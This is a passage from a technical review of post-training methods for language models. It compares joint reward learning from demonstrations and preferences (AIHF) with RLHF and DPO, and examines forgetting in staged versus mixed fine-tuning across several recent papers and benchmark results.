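Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, provide evidence for this explanation. Their method refits the reward model during reinforcement learning but uses only the original preference pairs, with no demonstrations in the reward loss, no new labels and no new responses for the refit. It gives each pair a weight that depends on how likely the current policy is to produce the two responses:

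w = [ π(y⁺|x) · π(y⁻|x) ] / [ π_SFT(y⁺|x) · π_SFT(y⁻|x) ].

Here π is the current policy and π_SFT is the SFT model that generated the pairs. A pair's weight is high when the current policy is more likely than the SFT model to produce both responses, so the refitted reward is most accurate on the kind of text the policy now produces.

Suppose the SFT model in the running example gives probabilities of 0.5 to A (the brush-off), 0.3 to B (the bare apology) and 0.2 to C (the apology with a reason and a date), and training has changed these to 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. A comparison of B with C now has a weight of 2.57, while a comparison of A with B has a weight of 0.35. The reward model is trained mainly to distinguish the two apologies, because the policy rarely writes the brush-off.

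This helps only if the reward model cannot represent the true reward exactly. A perfect reward model would be right for every response, so the weights wouldn't change the optimum. Ackermann and colleagues show that when the reward model is imperfect, the one that best fits the SFT model's responses generally differs from the one that best fits the current policy's responses. Collecting more preference pairs from the SFT model does not remove this difference.

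The weights can become extreme with long text. If training makes every token in two 100-token responses 10 per cent more likely, the weight of the pair is 1.1^200, or about 190 million. Ackermann and colleagues describe a standard remedy, raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0.1 would reduce the weight in this example to about 6.7 but introduce some bias. Refitting after every policy update would take too much computation, so they refit once every several updates.

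In experiments with Pythia and Qwen 2.5 models on summarization and chat, the method did better than DPO and PPO with a fixed reward. An updated reward can therefore beat a fixed one even when demonstrations are used only in the initial SFT, so we cannot tell from a comparison between AIHF and ordinary RLHF whether the demonstrations themselves improved the reward. The result does not show that updating the reward caused AIHF's gains, because the two methods update it differently and were tested on different datasets.

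### The 7-billion-parameter models

The larger runs used the 208,000 UltraChat demonstrations and 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Li and colleagues evaluated the trained models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages scores on six tests. The table also includes zephyr-7b-beta, a public model.

| Model | Demonstrations in the loss after SFT | New responses during training | Average (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
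| AIHF | Yes | Yes | 64.75 |
| Self-Play AIHF | Yes | Yes | 64.50 |
| Direct AIHF | Yes | No | 64.29 |
| DPO | No | No | 63.19 |
| zephyr-7b-beta | No | No | 61.68 |

Given the number of questions in the six tests, each average has a standard error of roughly half a point. Differences between models are somewhat more precise because the models answer the same questions. Even so, the gap of 0.25 between AIHF and the self-play form is too small to mean much, and the gap of 0.46 between AIHF and the direct form is weak evidence of a real difference. AIHF's lead of 1.56 over DPO is harder to attribute to the choice of questions, but it could still reflect differences in how the models were tuned.

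The two baselines illustrate how much tuning can matter. According to the model card for Hugging Face's *mistral-7b-sft-beta*, the starting checkpoint, zephyr-7b-beta was also trained from it with DPO. Zeng and colleagues note that zephyr-7b-beta learned from UltraFeedback. The DPO run and zephyr-7b-beta therefore shared a starting point, a type of loss and a source of preferences, yet their averages differ by 1.51 points, almost as much as AIHF's lead over the better of the two.

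Neither baseline has a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning stage, so the 7-billion-parameter results compare AIHF with SFT followed by DPO, not with the full sequential pipeline.

#### Online and offline training

AIHF trained its 7-billion-parameter policy with online DPO, while the DPO baseline learned from fixed pairs. Online training gives the policy feedback on its own mistakes, so it can help even without demonstrations, as it did in the summarization experiments by Swamy and colleagues. Zeng and colleagues cite another comparison, on Anthropic-HH, in which GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses 42 per cent of the time and DPO's 30 per cent, with ties in the rest.

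The experiments lack an online DPO baseline with a reward model trained only on UltraFeedback. That baseline would benefit from new responses as AIHF does, so any remaining gap would be easier to attribute to the joint objective. However, online training cannot explain AIHF's whole lead, because the direct form generates no new responses and still scored 1.10 points above DPO.

#### More training on the same demonstrations

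The starting checkpoint had already gone through SFT on UltraChat, as Hugging Face confirms, so the experiment compares two ways of continuing after SFT, one of which reuses the demonstrations. It does not compare joint training with SFT.

This extra use could improve the model even if it taught the model nothing about what the raters wanted. The model card gives a training loss of 0.937 per token and a validation loss of 0.940 after about two-thirds of a pass through the data. These losses are nearly equal, so the checkpoint shows little sign of memorizing its training data and may have had more to learn from it. ChatGPT wrote the UltraChat responses, and continuing to imitate a stronger model could easily help with arithmetic or factual questions. A fair baseline would therefore continue SFT on UltraChat for as long as AIHF uses it, then apply DPO or RLHF.

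Zeng, Liu and colleagues improved the same checkpoint using UltraChat alone, so the model evidently still had something to learn from those demonstrations. If the leaderboard scores are comparable, demonstration-only IRL gained 2.8 points, DPO on preferences about 3.2 and AIHF about 4.8. This modestly supports using both datasets after SFT, though the demonstration-only run also trained on new responses.

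#### The smallest weight worked best

The direct form did best with w₁ = 0.0001, the smallest weight that Li and colleagues tried. In the DPO term, the gradient for a new pair starts with a factor of β/2, which is 0.05 if β has its common value of 0.1. A demonstration's gradient has a factor of 0.0001, so it starts out 500 times weaker. The demonstrations are therefore hardly the main source of evidence, although their relative influence grows as the model fits the pairs and the DPO gradient shrinks.

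At w₁ = 0, the direct form is DPO. If the result had kept improving as the weight fell to zero, DPO would have scored higher than the direct form, but it scored 1.10 points lower. A tiny SFT term may help more than an even smaller one, which is plausible because the term might only need to stop the probability of good responses from collapsing. Alternatively, the DPO run may have used a different learning rate, length of training or other setting. Runs with weights below 0.0001, and one at exactly zero with every other setting unchanged, would distinguish these explanations.

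This result counts against the shared-likelihood account in particular, under which the weight should be about 3.4. The leaderboard does not measure likelihood, so a different weight might have matched the raters' preferences better. Still, the benchmark gains do not support treating the two datasets as equally reliable evidence.

### What the reward model gained

RewardBench tests the reward model directly by checking whether it gives the better response in a pair a higher score. Zeng and colleagues repeat the comparison from the AIHF paper and explain how the AIHF reward model was trained for it. The training set combined the UltraFeedback pairs with synthetic pairs, in which the preferred response was an UltraChat answer and the rejected response was the starting model's answer to the same prompt.

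| Accuracy (per cent) | Ordinary reward model | AIHF reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.11 | 94.4 |
| Chat Hard | 56.58 | 55.37 |
| Safety | 63.69 | 63.98 |
| Reasoning | 69.22 | 76.75 |
| Average | 71.15 | 72.63 |

This is probably the most informative comparison in the AIHF experiments. The rejected responses came from the starting model rather than a policy that kept changing, so the AIHF reward had no advantage from repeated updates. The result also doesn't depend on how well PPO or online DPO optimized the policy. Demonstrations made the reward model more accurate on average.

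The gain comes entirely from Reasoning, where accuracy rose by 7.5 points. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on Chat and 1.2 on Chat Hard and rose by 0.3 on Safety. Together, these three changes lower the average by about 0.4 points. The reward model that Zeng, Liu and colleagues trained on UltraChat alone was also strong on Reasoning, but weak on Safety. The demonstrations seem to contain information about reasoning that the UltraFeedback labels do not, and the combined reward model learns some of it. Adding demonstrations did not lower accuracy on Safety, where the labels presumably had more influence.

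However, the AIHF reward model also had more data. If it used all the demonstrations, it trained on about 269,000 pairs, 4.4 times as many as the ordinary reward model. Some of the gain may come from the extra training or from a wider range of prompts. UltraFeedback could provide a control. It has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, which gives six possible pairs per prompt. The experiments used about one pair per prompt, so an ordinary reward model could have trained on several times as many comparisons without new annotation.

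The reward computed from a DPO model averaged only 51.21 per cent accuracy, but this is weak evidence about AIHF. The figures imply that it was right about 37 per cent of the time on ordinary chat, which is worse than guessing, although it learned from the same UltraFeedback preferences as the ordinary reward model. Such a low score suggests a problem with the DPO baseline or with how the researchers computed its reward.

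Both the demonstrations and the preference labels came from OpenAI models, so they may also agree more closely than human writers and raters would. Using human writers and a separate group of human raters would test the shared-reward assumption more strictly.

### Tests with a known reward

Li and colleagues also tested AIHF on IMDb film reviews and on robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, and they report gains in both settings. In the IMDb test, a language model should continue a review so that it is positive, and a sentiment classifier provides the true reward. In MuJoCo, the robots learn to move, and the simulator calculates the true reward from their motion. Because the true reward is known, these gains are easier to interpret than a score from a judge whose preferences may differ from those in the training data.

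The MuJoCo run is also the only one in which AIHF starts from a random policy, so only it tests whether joint training can replace the initial imitation stage. But the result may not apply to text. A learned reward can help a walking robot recover from positions that no demonstration covers, whereas a language model has much simpler dynamics and already writes fluently when joint training starts.

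These tests are also easier for joint estimation because one known reward produces both the expert behaviour and the preference labels, so the shared-reward assumption is true by design. The results can show whether the algorithm makes good use of two consistent datasets, but not whether real writers and raters are consistent with each other. Some of the preference data were of lower quality than the demonstrations, which makes the task harder for a reward model, but the true reward can still rank two poor trajectories correctly.

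AIHF also updated its reward hundreds of times during a MuJoCo run, while the RLHF reward stayed fixed. So even in these experiments, AIHF's lead over RLHF could come partly from the reward updates and not only from combining demonstrations and preferences.

### A control that would separate the causes

A better experiment would vary what data the reward learns from separately from how often it is updated. The following runs would do this.

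| Run | Data for the reward model | Updates to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | Preference pairs | None after the first fit |
| Fixed joint reward | Preference pairs, plus demonstrations paired with the starting model's responses | None after the first fit |
| Updated RLHF | Preference pairs, reweighted towards the current policy | Repeated |
| AIHF | Preference pairs, plus demonstrations paired with the current policy's responses | Repeated |
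| Placebo | As in AIHF, but with responses from the starting model in place of the demonstrations | Repeated |

If the demonstrations contain useful information about the reward, the fixed joint reward should lead to a better policy than ordinary RLHF. If most of AIHF's advantage comes from updating the reward, updated RLHF should perform nearly as well as AIHF.

The placebo would test the most plausible alternative explanation more directly. In the earlier example of a faulty reward for flattery, the reference model wrote the page of flattery 1 per cent of the time and the trained policy 59 per cent, so demonstrations without flattery lowered the page's reward by an average of 0.59 per update. If responses from the starting model replaced the demonstrations, the term would raise that reward 1 per cent of the time and lower it 59 per cent, an average decrease of 0.58. The placebo would therefore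 correct this error almost as quickly as human demonstrations, even though it contains no information about what people consider a good answer. Only the part of AIHF's gain that disappears under the placebo could be credited to the content of the demonstrations.

All five runs should start from the same checkpoint and use the same reference model, policy algorithm and number of generated responses. They should also have the same amount of SFT on the demonstrations, including any extra SFT needed to match AIHF's repeated use of them. Wiliński and colleagues similarly gave one of their baselines, which optimized a simple average of helpfulness and harmlessness scores, the same step budget, learning rate and KL coefficient as their own method, so the main difference was the reward. Repeating each run with several random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

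Even a gain over the placebo would not prove that demonstrators and raters share a reward, because good demonstrations could teach the model new skills that any judge would reward. A more specific test would hold back some labels from the same raters and check whether adding demonstrations helps the reward model predict them. RewardBench is close to this test, but its labels don't come from those raters. For Anthropic-HH, the researchers would also need to compare against an ordinary reward model trained on the complete pairs from which the demonstrations came.

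### Replications and later comparisons

No independent replication of AIHF appears to have been published, and no later paper from another group appears to use it as a baseline. The tutorial by Zeng and colleagues (October 2026), which shares authors with the AIHF paper, presents AIHF's results alongside DPO, SPIN, RPO and other methods. It adds detail about the experiment but repeats the same RewardBench scores rather than reporting a second test.

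The closest independent evidence comes from robotics. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) trained reward models on six kinds of synthetic feedback, including demonstrations and comparisons, and tested them in MuJoCo. It concludes that joint reward models "can perform well" but need further study. The result supports learning from several kinds of feedback in general, but the experiments did not involve language models or test AIHF's likelihood or alternating algorithm.

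All the AIHF language-model results come from 2024 experiments on models with at most 7 billion parameters, which are small and weak by the standards of late 2026. A stronger starting model might need demonstrations less, or it might learn a more accurate reward from them. The experiments don't show which, because the comparison with a full RLHF pipeline used only the 1-billion-parameter model.

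## Forgetting when preference training follows fine-tuning

Joint training may also outperform the sequential pipeline by reducing forgetting, a problem largely separate from reward estimation. SFT and preference training update the same network, so fitting the preference pairs in the second stage can also change the model's answers to prompts that appear only in the demonstrations. The second stage's loss has no term to correct this.

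Forgetting comes from the order of the updates to shared parameters, and it can happen whether or not demonstrators and raters share a reward. The statistical argument, by contrast, concerned how much weight each dataset receives. It holds even if the model is a table with a separate entry for every response, where training on one prompt can't affect the responses to another. The KL penalty offers limited protection against forgetting because it measures change only on the prompts used in the second stage. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando, Shen and colleagues, 2024) argues that such a penalty cannot prevent forgetting when the two datasets differ, and proposes alternating between the two losses instead.

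### A theorem about sequential training

Fernando and colleagues score a model with parameters θ by the combined loss

f(θ) = λ · L_DPO(θ) + (1 − λ) · L_SFT(θ),

where λ lies between 0 and 1. Apart from its overall scale, this is the direct form of the joint objective with w₁ = (1 − λ)/λ. The optimality gap is the difference between f(θ) and its lowest possible value.

The analysis assumes that the model gives each response a score θ·φ(x,y) and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. The features φ(x,y) and the reference model are fixed, and the features have bounded length. Both losses are then convex in θ, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. These assumptions describe a language model in which only the output layer learns. Full fine-tuning also changes the features, so the losses are no longer convex.

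The sequential method in the theorem takes T gradient steps on the DPO loss and then T steps on the SFT loss, the reverse of the usual order. Fernando and colleagues prove that for some datasets and every λ strictly between 0 and 1, the expected gap stays above a positive constant however large T is.

The proof uses one preference pair, one demonstration and a single parameter. The two prompts are different, but their features are linked so that raising θ makes the demonstrated response more likely and the preferred response less likely. With β = 1 and a reference parameter of zero, a simplification of their example, the losses are

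L_DPO = log(1 + e^(θ/2)) and L_SFT = log(1 + e^(−θ/2)).

At λ = 0.5, the combined loss has its minimum, 0.69, at θ = 0. Suppose training starts there and DPO moves θ to −4. The same number of equally small SFT steps then moves θ to about 3.2, where the combined loss is 0.98. Longer training makes the result worse, because nothing in either dataset stops θ from moving further in the direction that dataset pushes it.

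The constructed example proves that sequential training can fail, but it depends on a conflict between the losses. If both datasets reflected one reward exactly, the model could represent any policy, and π0 were the pretrained model, then with unlimited data both losses would be lowest at the same policy. The second stage would have no gradient there. Fernando and colleagues looked for conflicts in their real data by matching similar prompts across the two datasets and comparing the answers. They found some signs of inconsistency, but nothing as clear as in the constructed example.

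The theorem also measures success by the combined loss, which only the joint method minimizes directly. A higher combined loss does not necessarily mean worse answers. In the running example, SFT gives C (the apology with a reason and a date) a probability of 0.53, and reinforcement learning from that model raises it to 0.80. The SFT loss on the demonstrations rises from 1.00 to 1.24, which counts as forgetting, but the expected reward also rises, from 1.35 to 1.76. Showing that forgetting does harm requires testing what the model can do.

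### Alternating between the losses

The obvious joint method, which Fernando and colleagues call Mix, computes both losses at every step and adds them. They propose two cheaper methods. The first, ALRIGHT, chooses a loss at random:

1. Toss a coin that lands heads with probability λ.
2. On heads, draw a preference pair and take one gradient step on the DPO loss.
3. On tails, draw a demonstration and take one gradient step on the SFT loss.

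On average, each step follows the gradient of the combined loss. Under the same assumptions, and with step sizes proportional to 1/√T, the expected gap shrinks as log T/√T. This guarantee covers every dataset with bounded features, while the negative result for sequential training covers only some datasets.

The second method, MAXRIGHT, works on whichever loss is further from its best value:

1. Draw a preference pair and a demonstration.
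2. Compute how far each loss exceeds the lowest value reached by training on that loss alone.
3. Multiply the DPO excess by λ and the SFT excess by 1 − λ, and take a gradient step on the loss with the larger result.

To save time, the experiments compute both losses only every ten steps and use stored values in between. MAXRIGHT also needs two preliminary training runs to find the lowest value of each loss, but these values work for any λ. It has no convergence theorem, and because it targets the larger excess instead of the sum, it can produce a different model from ALRIGHT at the same λ.

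### Results on Pythia and Llama

Fernando and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia-1B and Llama 3 8B using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and keeps the original weights fixed. The preference pairs came from a version of Anthropic-HH, and GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations.

On Pythia, sequential training favoured whichever loss came last. When SFT came second, this held even after five passes of DPO and only one of SFT. When DPO came second, the sequential model did better on the DPO loss and generally worse on the SFT loss.

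The Llama experiments used 24,000 demonstrations and 6,000 preference pairs. The sequential runs did SFT before DPO and split four passes between them as three and one, two and two, or one and three, to correspond to λ = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 respectively. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4-Turbo chose the model's answer over the dataset's preferred answer.

| Measure (per cent) | Sequential | Mix | ALRIGHT | MAXRIGHT |
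|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, λ = 0.25 | 73.18 | 73.45 | 74.66 | 72.35 |
| MMLU, λ = 0.5 | 72.80 | 73.40 | 72.65 | 73.42 |
| MMLU, λ = 0.75 | 72.68 | 72.29 | 75.50 | 74.24 |
| Win rate, λ = 0.25 | 57.19 | 81.88 | 88.28 | 86.56 |
| Win rate, λ = 0.5 | 65.62 | 84.22 | 85.78 | 86.09 |
| Win rate, λ = 0.75 | 59.38 | 88.42 | 87.34 | 83.75 |

The differences on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, are small and inconsistent. Fernando and colleagues write that ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT consistently surpass the baselines on it, but each scores below sequential training at one value of λ. Win rates differ much more, by 20 to 31 percentage points between the sequential model and the two new methods.

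The sequential model's win rate is surprisingly the lowest, since it finished with preference training and the test prompts come from the preference dataset. DPO may have undone the detailed style that the model had learned from GPT-4's demonstrations. In a sample answer about what goes in a tackle box, a sequentially trained model begins "Lures for fish. And stuff. Hooks." The jointly trained models give full lists. This looks like forgetting, but GPT-4-Turbo may also rate answers higher when they resemble GPT-4's. The table has no result for SFT alone, which would show whether preference training lowered the win rate.

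Some of the gap could also reflect overfitting, because the joint methods stopped training once their losses reached a target, while the sequential runs always completed every pass.

Mix took up to 58 per cent longer than sequential training on Llama and up to 53 per cent longer on Pythia. ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT took about as long as sequential training, so a developer who wants to use both losses has little reason to choose Mix.

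### UFT against two stages

Wang and colleagues provide a second comparison with UFT, the method that gives each demonstration the maximum score. They trained on 20,000 examples from UltraChat and 20,000 from HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses. UFT used both in one stage. The sequential runs did SFT on UltraChat, then trained on HelpSteer2 with DPO, KTO (which learns from responses labelled good or bad), or UNA. Like UFT, UNA fits the implicit reward to given scores, so SFT followed by UNA is the closest control for the effect of training in stages.

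| Model and training | Newer leaderboard | Older leaderboard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SFT | 29.87 | 63.17 | 6.33 |
| Mistral 7B, SFT then DPO | 29.09 | 62.84 | 4.81 |
| Mistral 7B, SFT then UNA | 29.16 | 63.02 | 5.24 |
| Mistral 7B, UFT | 32.81 | 64.34 | 6.78 |
| Qwen 32B, SFT | 48.88 | 77.91 | 7.85 |
| Qwen 32B, SFT then DPO | 49.24 | 77.48 | 8.64 |
| Qwen 32B, SFT then UNA | 51.13 | 79.58 | 8.57 |
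| Qwen 32B, UFT | 52.39 | 80.29 | 8.67 |

On Mistral, preference training after SFT made the model worse at conversation than SFT alone, and UFT avoided this. UFT's lead over SFT followed by UNA on the newer leaderboard comes mostly from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. UFT scored 46.0 on IFEval, while SFT followed by UNA scored 26.8.

However, the sequential Mistral models look broken. On AlpacaEval, another test of open-ended answers, their responses were five to seven times as long as the SFT model's and nearly as long as the untuned model's. They seem to no longer stop when the answer is complete. Forgetting could cause this, but so could a fault in the second stage, such as preference data without an end-of-response marker. Because these models do so much worse than the SFT model they started from, they are a poor guide to the behavior of well-tuned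 pipelines.

The Qwen results are more believable, and the gap between the two methods is much smaller. SFT followed by UNA improved on SFT alone on all three measures, and UFT beat it by 1.26 points on the newer leaderboard, 0.71 on the older and 0.10 on MT-Bench. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are harmed less by sequential training. That may be true, but the two models also come from different families.

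Training on both datasets in one stage does not stop them from competing either. When Wang and colleagues increased the UltraChat examples from 16,000 to 260,000 and kept the HelpSteer2 data fixed, Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 56.7 to 50.2.

### Staged and mixed training with checkable answers

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive recent comparison, covering all of training from pretraining onward. It treats every stage as maximum likelihood on some source of text. For reinforcement learning, the model writes 16 answers to each problem and a program checks them. Training then raises the likelihood of the correct answers, each weighted by one over the fraction that were correct. In this framework, ordinary staged training uses one source at a time, while "unified" training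 lets the sources overlap.

The rewards here come from verifiable answers rather than preference pairs, with no fitted reward model. The results are therefore evidence about whether to train in stages, but not about whether demonstrators and raters share a reward.

In one set of experiments, a model with 124 million parameters solved puzzles about which person lives on which floor. The staged version finished pretraining, then learned from worked solutions (midtraining), then did reinforcement learning. The unified version mixed worked solutions into the end of pretraining and into reinforcement learning.

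The best staged configuration solved 24.5 per cent of puzzles with eight or nine people and 16.9 per cent of those with ten or eleven. Its coverage, the chance that at least one of 16 answers was correct, was 73.5 per cent on the smaller puzzles and 64.8 per cent on the larger ones. On puzzles with 12 people, which never appeared in training, accuracy was 5.6 per cent and coverage 35.9 per cent. The best unified configurations were more accurate on all three sets.

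At matched compute, the comparison is less one-sided. On the two puzzle sizes used in training, unified training was more accurate at the smallest and largest budgets, and staged training was more accurate at intermediate ones. The paper is inconsistent about coverage on these puzzles. The main text reports higher coverage for staged training, but the appendix reports higher coverage for unified training at small and large budgets. On the 12-person puzzles, unified training had higher accuracy and coverage at almost every budget. The search somewhat favoured unified training, since Song and colleagues compared the best results from 25 unified mixtures with the best from only six staged configurations.

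The unified models forgot far less than the staged ones. Before reinforcement learning, the unified models had a loss of about 2.54 per token on held-out pretraining text, the same as a model that had never seen the puzzles. The staged model that forgot least had a loss of 4.14. The one that later became most accurate had a loss of 12.4, which is worse than treating every token as equally likely (about 10.8). But the experiment used a tiny model and trained it for a whole stage on only puzzle solutions, so the results show an extreme case of forgetting rather than the usual amount.

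A second set of experiments is closer to normal practice. Song and colleagues trained a model with 757 million parameters on mathematics problems using reinforcement learning, and mixed in varying amounts of a broad corpus of web text, mathematics, code and question answering. In the staged version, they trained the model on this corpus before reinforcement learning. They matched these runs on the number of updates, not total compute.

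| Result | Before this training | Staged | No added text | 2 per cent added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 accuracy | 6.5 | 17.0 | 16.8 | 16.7 |
| MATH-500 coverage, 256 answers | 70.2 | 78.0 | 78.2 | 78.4 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 17.8 | 31.4 | 32.7 | 31.3 |
| SciQ accuracy (science questions) | 51.0 | 53.0 | 50.2 | 67.0 |
| MBPP+ accuracy (programming) | 21.1 | 25.7 | 25.4 | 19.2 |
| Change in held-out loss | 0 | +0.047 | +0.074 | −0.127 |

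Mixing improved retention and performance on science questions, and barely changed performance in mathematics. It also eliminated the model's gains in programming, even though the corpus included code. In a later round of reinforcement learning on programming, the models trained with mixing started behind the model trained in stages but overtook it.

### How much current pipelines forget

Staged training is still the norm in 2026, and Song and colleagues describe it as the convention they want to replace. In *Jais 2* (2026), the Jais Team reports training a family of Arabic and English models with up to 70 billion parameters in the usual order of continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, and then preference alignment with DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt.

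Training in stages would work badly if each stage erased much of what came before. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) measured these losses in almost 30 combinations of model and training method, using 12 public benchmarks. Their paper, *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counts a question as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before a stage and wrongly afterwards. Average accuracy can hide forgetting because gains offset losses. If a model forgets 15 questions in 100 but correctly answers 5 it previously got wrong, its accuracy drops by only 10 points.

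They also subtract the losses expected from lucky guesses. If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80 to 70 per cent, the correction is about 2 points, so 15 lost answers in 100 would count as about 13.

Harmon and colleagues found low to moderate forgetting after instruction tuning, mostly on questions about culture and factual knowledge, along with gains in mathematics. Larger models forgot less. Training base models on reasoning produced similar losses and larger gains. Results were mixed when instruction-tuned models received large amounts of reasoning training, and models trained on a narrow set of programming data forgot a lot. Some of this apparent forgetting was a failure to follow the answer format, such as putting the answer inside code, and may not mean that the knowledge was lost.

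They rate the effect reported by Fernando and colleagues as low, at about 2 per cent on MMLU. That rating is fair for knowledge, but it doesn't account for the much larger gap in win rate. Their own study compares models on knowledge the models had before post-training, so it can't show how much of the style or skill learned in SFT is lost during preference training. Measuring that loss would require testing the same model after SFT and again after DPO or RLHF, on tasks that the demonstrations taught.

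### Keeping demonstrations in the second stage

The simplest way to reduce forgetting while keeping the pipeline is to include some of the earlier data in the later stage. Song and colleagues note that OpenAI did this with InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, by adding the likelihood of pretraining text to the PPO objective to limit drops in performance on public benchmarks.

If the second stage uses demonstrations instead of pretraining text and DPO instead of PPO, it has the same loss as the direct form of AIHF. Li and colleagues started their larger direct-form run after SFT, so it was in effect a sequential pipeline of this kind. Preventing forgetting is a good reason to add the demonstration term, even for someone who doesn't believe that demonstrations and preferences share a reward.

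The other remedies look weaker. Harmon and colleagues averaged the weights from before and after a stage, but this did not reliably help. In one case, adding even a little of the earlier checkpoint severely damaged the model. Song and colleagues tested KL penalties of several strengths in the mathematics experiment. Stronger penalties reduced the rise in held-out loss, but the strongest also substantially reduced accuracy and coverage in mathematics, and none matched the overall results of mixing in text.

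When Song and colleagues added pretraining text during reinforcement learning on the puzzles, held-out loss fell in all eight configurations, but accuracy and coverage on the puzzles also fell in most of them. The amount needed may be very small, however. In the mathematics experiment, with a target of 0.1 per cent of tokens from the broad corpus, held-out loss fell by 0.015 instead of rising by 0.074. Programming accuracy on MBPP+ fell only from 25.4 to 24.8 per cent, and accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at about 17 per cent.
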